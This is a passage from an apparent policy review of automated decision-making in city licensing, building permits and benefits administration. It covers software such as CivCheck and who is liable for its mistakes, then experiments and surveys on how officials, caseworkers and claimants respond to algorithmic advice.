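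Inspecting private homes is more intrusive. In 2020 Amsterdam described a model for suspected illegal holiday lets in its public algorithm register. When somebody reported an address, the model used past housing-fraud cases to estimate the chance that the owner was letting it illegally, and staff used the estimate to decide which reports to investigate first. The model ranked only reported addresses, so it could not find illegal lets that neighbours tolerated, and it could not stop people from reporting neighbours they disliked. The city does not appear to have published how often the high-ranked reports proved justified, though it could easily do so because each investigation ends with a finding.

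### Licences that software grants

There is even less evidence on fully automatic licensing. In 2018 the Chinese city of Shenzhen introduced *miaopi*, or "approval in seconds", for university graduates registering as residents, and later extended it to registering small businesses. Software compares the application with government databases and approves it if the details match. Officials publicise its speed, but there seems to be no independent evaluation of how many approvals are wrong.

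Registering a small business suits a rule engine, because it is close to an entitlement and the authority already holds most of the facts. A trader who has to wait three weeks for a routine registration loses income needlessly. The more serious mistakes are likely to be wrongful approvals, such as when someone registers a business in another person's name. A city could look for these by phoning a random sample of newly registered owners.

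Western cities have generally promised not to go this far with building permits. An official in Kelowna, British Columbia, told Walker in 2024 that the city would never let an AI bot issue one.

### Who answers for a wrong pass

Suppose permit software passes a design for a backyard cottage too close to the boundary. If a reviewer notices, the owner has to redraw the plans and loses a month or so. If nobody notices until the cottage is built, the owner may have to alter it, and the neighbour may have lived with a fire risk in the meantime.

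The vendor places responsibility for mistakes on the city. Cyrus Symoom, co-chief executive of Clariti, which bought CivCheck, told Sequeira that the program only checks facts and that the planner must properly vet any mistake. Honolulu places responsibility largely on the applicant, warning that a pass neither replaces the official review nor guarantees a permit.

American law mostly supports the cities. Under the model residential code on which many local codes are based, issuing a permit does not approve any violation of the code, so even a permit signed by an official may not protect an owner. In *Taylor v. Stevens County* (1988), the Supreme Court of Washington, Seattle's state, held that the duty to comply with building codes rests with builders, developers and permit applicants, not with local government. The buyers of a defective house therefore could not recover damages from the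 county for issuing the permit. A court would have to reason very differently to make a city pay for wrong advice from its pre-screening software. Estonia's Supreme Court, by contrast, made the authority responsible for the accuracy of its automated felling permits, but that case was about whether the permits were valid, not about compensation.

Making the applicant responsible is fair to an architect, who knows the code and draws the plans, but harsher on a homeowner whose city requires her to use the software. She will naturally take a pass to mean that the design complies, which was one of the worries Seattle's staff listed. In the Seattle test, CivCheck missed about 81 corrections in 57 applications. A pass should therefore come with a list of what the software checked and, more importantly, what it did not.

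Reviewers may make the same mistake as homeowners. Seattle's staff also worried that colleagues would look only at the items on the checklist, and a reviewer who trusts a pass will not catch the software's errors. Seattle's projected savings come from applicants fixing faults earlier, so they do not require reviewers to skip anything. But a city that bought software to clear a backlog will be tempted to shorten the reviews too, and applications that the software wrongly passed would then get permits.

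The vendor is often best placed to find a faulty rule, since CivCheck works with more than 20 cities and could see the same mistake in several. A city could require in its contract that the vendor report every such error and recheck all the plans that passed under the old rule. By then, a cottage too close to the boundary might be expensive to fix, but for a missing carbon monoxide alarm the city would only have to write to the owner.

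## Experiments and surveys on officials, claimants and the public

Most rules on automated decisions, including Canada's directive and the EU's AI Act, rely on a person who can correct the software. But an official may accept a wrong result, which psychologists call *automation bias*, or reject a correct one, which they call *algorithm aversion*.

Review helps only if officials fix more decisions than they spoil. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. An official corrects 60 of the 100 but also changes 8 percent of the 900 correct results, or 72 of them. There are now 112 wrong decisions, although the official caught most of the software's errors. If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors the official corrects and *w* the share of correct results the official spoils, review helps when

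*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*

In this example, *w* would have to be below 6.7 percent. An agency that expects a check to halve its wrong denials assumes its reviewers are much better than these.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, urge researchers to take such biases seriously. They had tested for these biases in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

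In the first experiment, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert. In the second, which varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no greater deference to the algorithm, but it did not replicate the effect of the teacher's ethnic background.

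Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits affair, then very recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had not tested civil servants before the affair, so they cannot confirm it. Their finding on deference also doesn't show how readily officials accept advice, because officials who accepted almost all of it or almost none would in either case treat the algorithm and the expert alike.

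If selective acceptance does occur in benefits offices, a risk score that is equally precise for every group could still lead to unequal treatment, because officials would question it less when it flagged a minority claimant.

### Green's critique of human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress officials' discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect of them.

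Officials who don't simply approve the software's result can also make decisions worse. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode the software's recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations, which are often part of "meaningful" oversight, can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. People also give more weight to whatever factor the software emphasises, often without noticing.

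Green also objects that a nominal reviewer protects the people who chose the system from blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although the department's leaders had chosen the software. Green would require agencies to justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing, with evidence that staff can oversee it, and to obtain public approval before using it.

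His case against untested oversight is convincing, but much of his evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory tasks, where people had to judge a prediction about the future. An official checking whether software read a payslip correctly has an easier job. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) also provides some evidence on the other side. It studied child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose screening tool sometimes showed them wrong scores. The staff overrode many of the errors, probably because they had information about the family besides the score.

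### Caseworkers with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the software is wrong. They recruited 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles at nonprofits that help people apply for SNAP food benefits. These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a doctor.

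The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question. They had prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could control how many were wrong.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even the poor chatbots made caseworkers more accurate on average, but wrong suggestions greatly reduced their accuracy. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38 percent of the time working alone, 73 percent with a correct suggestion and about 19 percent with a wrong one.

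If a correct suggestion raises accuracy by *g* points and a wrong one lowers it by *l*, a chatbot helps on average when it is right more than *l* / (*g* + *l*) of the time. Here that threshold is 19 / (35 + 19), or only about 35 percent. It is much higher for easy questions, which caseworkers got right at least 75 percent of the time on their own. A wrong suggestion cut their accuracy on these questions by about two-thirds, or 50 points, and a correct one could add at most 25 points, so the chatbot would have to be right at least two-thirds of the time to do no harm. A chatbot that is right 60 percent of the time would therefore help with hard questions but lower accuracy on easy ones.

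Caseworkers also ignored good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "underreliance plateau" and think it will matter more than wrong suggestions as chatbots improve. Both problems probably arose because caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they reported following it about 70 percent of the time. Persuading them to trust the chatbot more would help if it was accurate but lead them to repeat more of its errors if it was not.

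The experiment probably exaggerates some effects because the researchers chose the most plausible wrong suggestions and the most helpful correct ones, and caseworkers could not look anything up. More than a third of the caseworkers failed an attention check, though their accuracy did not differ significantly from the others'. The researchers note that such inattention may resemble a normal working day.

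Nava, whose chatbot inspired the study, employs one of the study's authors. Nava says its chatbot cites sources and has guardrails that prevent hallucinations (invented answers). In the researchers' test, the chatbot answered 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76 percent of the same kind of questions in open form. The leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 77 percent on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a separate test of 459 SNAP questions. Newer models may do better, but these scores fall in or near the range where the caseworkers' gains began to level off.

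The experiment cannot show whether caseworkers would keep using such a tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot in which use tended to decline over time. It also reports an average accuracy gain of 40 percent, which is roughly the experiment's 21-point gain as a share of the 49 percent accuracy that caseworkers achieved alone.

A caseworker can stop some wrong answers before they reach a client. Ho and colleagues recount that a chatbot New York City offered directly to the public wrongly told landlords they could reject tenants with federal housing vouchers. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that some states are introducing chatbots to answer Medicaid recipients' questions about their eligibility, and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards.

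### A trial inside an unemployment office

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with officials who decide real claims. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, a Colorado adjudicator writes questions to one or both of them. The researchers trained a language model to suggest topics and draft these questions, using past claims handled by the agency's most experienced staff.

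Eight adjudicators drafted questions for 200 old claims in which the worker had quit, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Because adjudicators differ a lot, this design compared each one with themselves. Six members of the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then compared drafts in pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

The tool saved the eight adjudicators an average of only four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance, and reviewers did not prefer the drafts written with it. All eight adjudicators still called it useful. Their questionnaires averaged 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it. The tool helped them finish simple claims quickly, but on complex claims editing took up the time saved.

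An agency that compared its new tool only with old files would have credited the software with improvements that adjudicators also made without it. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent in 54 percent of comparisons and preferred the originals in 31 percent, though with only 90 comparisons this result is uncertain (*p* = 0.1). Reviewers also preferred what the trial adjudicators wrote without the tool to the original questions, by 56 percent to 26. The adjudicators may have been better than average, or may have taken more care because they had more time without a backlog and knew that researchers were watching.

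Magesh and colleagues found little sign of automation bias. Adjudicators used the model's draft unchanged 22 percent of the time and discarded it only 1 percent of the time, and reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones. These results are encouraging, but editing a draft shows only that somebody read it. An adjudicator could edit five suggested questions and still not notice that the most important one was missing.

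The tool seemed to help two adjudicators who said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers preferred colleagues' drafts to those the two wrote without the tool, but this difference disappeared when they used it. If this held for new staff generally, the tool could make outcomes depend less on who handles a claim, but two people are far too few to establish that.

The trial also did not measure whether claimants received the right decision, because the adjudicators only wrote questions for old claims and nobody answered them. The model was small by current standards, since the agency required it to run on its own secure computers. A stronger model might need less editing.

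### When review seems to help

No experiment here varied all the conditions that might make review work, so the evidence for each comes from comparing quite different studies.

Reviewers' time is probably the most important factor and the easiest to take away. Earlier research summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* links time pressure and complex tasks to overreliance on software. Agencies often buy software because they have too many files, so reviewers are likely to be busiest where agencies rely on their checks most. The Colorado result came from people without a backlog and may not hold for reviewers who have one.

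Reviewers also need information that does not come from the software. Colorado's adjudicators had statements from the worker and the employer, while the Los Angeles caseworkers had only the question and their own knowledge. Green considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion. Seattle's reviewers did something similar when they tested CivCheck. Deciding first takes longer, which defeats the purpose if the agency bought the software to save time.

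A reviewer's judgement makes no difference without the authority to override, as with Australia's aged care tool. But judges' overrides show that authority alone is not enough. Some agencies require a written justification or a supervisor's approval for every override, a practice that Green says researchers still need to evaluate. Such rules might discourage careless overrides, but they also make it easier to accept a wrong result than to override it. An agency could also require reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

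Finally, reviewers cannot learn when to distrust software if nobody tells them how their past decisions turned out. Galdón-Clavell found that analysts at Barcelona's public employment service drew up shortlists without recording their reasons, and that the service did not systematically track what happened to the candidates. The Los Angeles caseworkers apparently received no feedback while answering their 45 questions either, and they did not get better at judging the chatbot.

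An agency could test its reviewers by mixing old files with results known to be wrong into their usual work, without sending out decisions on those files. It would also need to include old files with correct results, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

### What claimants and other people would accept

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, asked people in 2022 to choose between a public servant and an AI program that decided benefit claims faster but wrongly rejected more of them. Their 987 American participants were representative by age, sex and ethnicity, and about a fifth were benefit claimants. About half of the 1,462 British participants were on Universal Credit.

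On average, Americans would accept a loss of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy to get a decision one week sooner, and British participants would accept a loss of 5 points. For 10,000 claims, the American figure means 10,000 fewer weeks of waiting and 240 more wrongful rejections, or about 42 weeks saved per rejection. The British figure means 500 more wrongful rejections, or 20 weeks saved per rejection. All the claimants share the time saved, but the harm from the errors falls entirely on the 240 or 500 people wrongly rejected.

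Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide claims, by 5.9 points on a 100-point scale in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' willingness, by 6.4 and 4.2 points, even when the British participants could earn a little money for accurate guesses. British claimants estimated non-claimants' views almost correctly. These gaps are consistent but modest, since individual answers varied much more. They show that a poll of the whole population would mostly measure the views of people who will never file a claim.

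Dong and colleagues also told some British participants that claimants could ask a person to reconsider a rejection. Participants believed this, but it did not change their preferences. Even when the AI was as fast and accurate as a public servant, people slightly preferred the public servant.

The AI in these surveys was never more accurate than the official, so the results do not show whether claimants would accept software that made fewer mistakes. That is a serious gap because human error rates are high in some programmes. The choices were also hypothetical, and participants made them before most people had used a chatbot. Someone with overdue rent might value a week saved much more than the participants did.

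There is little recent research on public opinion. *AI-Powered SNAP Modernization* (2025), from APHSA, an association of American human services agencies, reports the views of current and recent SNAP participants, who are the right people to ask. No recent national poll appears to describe a specific eligibility decision and compare claimants' views with everyone else's.

### What 52 advocates said about Social Security

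*In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse* (Savin, Freitag and Borus, 2026) is based on interviews with 52 lawyers and benefits specialists between July and September 2025. They worked at 32 American nonprofits that help more than 8,000 people a year with disability benefits. The interviewees reported longer waits, more denials and more errors, and some described clients who lost their homes or died while waiting.

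Many of the problems follow from staff cuts. In 2025 the Social Security Administration made the largest staff reduction in its history and merged ten regional offices into four. Advocates lost the contacts who used to correct mistakes when a local office would not, and said the remaining staff were overworked or untrained for their new duties.

Other problems come from automated customer service, not from software that decides claims. A new phone system with an AI chatbot rerouted callers away from the office they wanted, and SSA pushed people towards online services. These changes were hardest on people with psychiatric, cognitive or communication disabilities, unstable housing or poor internet access. The advocates also complained about policies that don't involve staffing or automation, such as withholding benefits at a higher rate to recover overpayments.

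These causes are hard to separate. If an office had enough staff, a caller whom the phone chatbot misunderstood could go there and speak to someone. SSA made the changes within months of each other, and interviews cannot show how much damage each would have done alone. Nor can they show whether the additional denials came from tired examiners, policy or the software that reads medical records. The researchers' first recommendation is to hire enough staff instead of replacing them with automation, and another is to let callers bypass the chatbot.

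Interviews can show how a problem arises but not how common it is, and advocates mostly see cases that have gone wrong. The researchers published with two disability rights organisations but say the organisations did not direct the contents. They wrote in Fortune (2026) that many advocates feared retaliation from the Trump administration. They used pseudonyms, so outsiders cannot check the individual accounts. The study did not include people without an advocate, who may well have fared worse.

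SSA describes its service much more favorably. In Axios' *Trump's Social Security shakeup is hurting the disabled and poor, advocates say* (2025), its press officer said that almost 90 percent of callers were satisfied or better, based on data the agency collects after every call. In Nextgov's *Accessing Social Security disability benefits became harder in 2025, researchers find* (2026), a spokesperson responded to the interview study by saying that SSA regularly acts on feedback from advocates. SSA's account and the study's findings could both be true, because most callers may have simple questions that a chatbot answers well, and callers who give up in frustration are probably less likely to rate the service.

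The interviews are also relevant to SSA's shrinking backlog of disability claims. Savin and colleagues cite an analysis of SSA data showing that applications fell by 7 percent in a year, and note that SSA was denying more claims at the first stage. Both changes would shrink the backlog even if service did not improve.

### No experiments on planners or licensing officers

None of these experiments or surveys covers zoning, building permits or trading licences. The nearest evidence is Seattle's interviews and staff comments on CivCheck, which record opinions about the tool but don't measure its effect on decisions.

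Some findings may carry over to planning. A planner who receives a drafted report is in a similar position to the Colorado adjudicators, and might also spend the time saved on editing it. Green's point about emphasis could matter even more in planning. A draft that discusses parking at length and privacy in one line might shift the balance between them, even if every sentence is true.

The Los Angeles method would not work for discretionary permits, because it needs cases with known correct answers. A council could instead give officers the same past application and randomly choose which of them see the software's recommendation before writing their own view. It could then compare how often the two groups recommend refusal and which of the neighbours' objections they mention.
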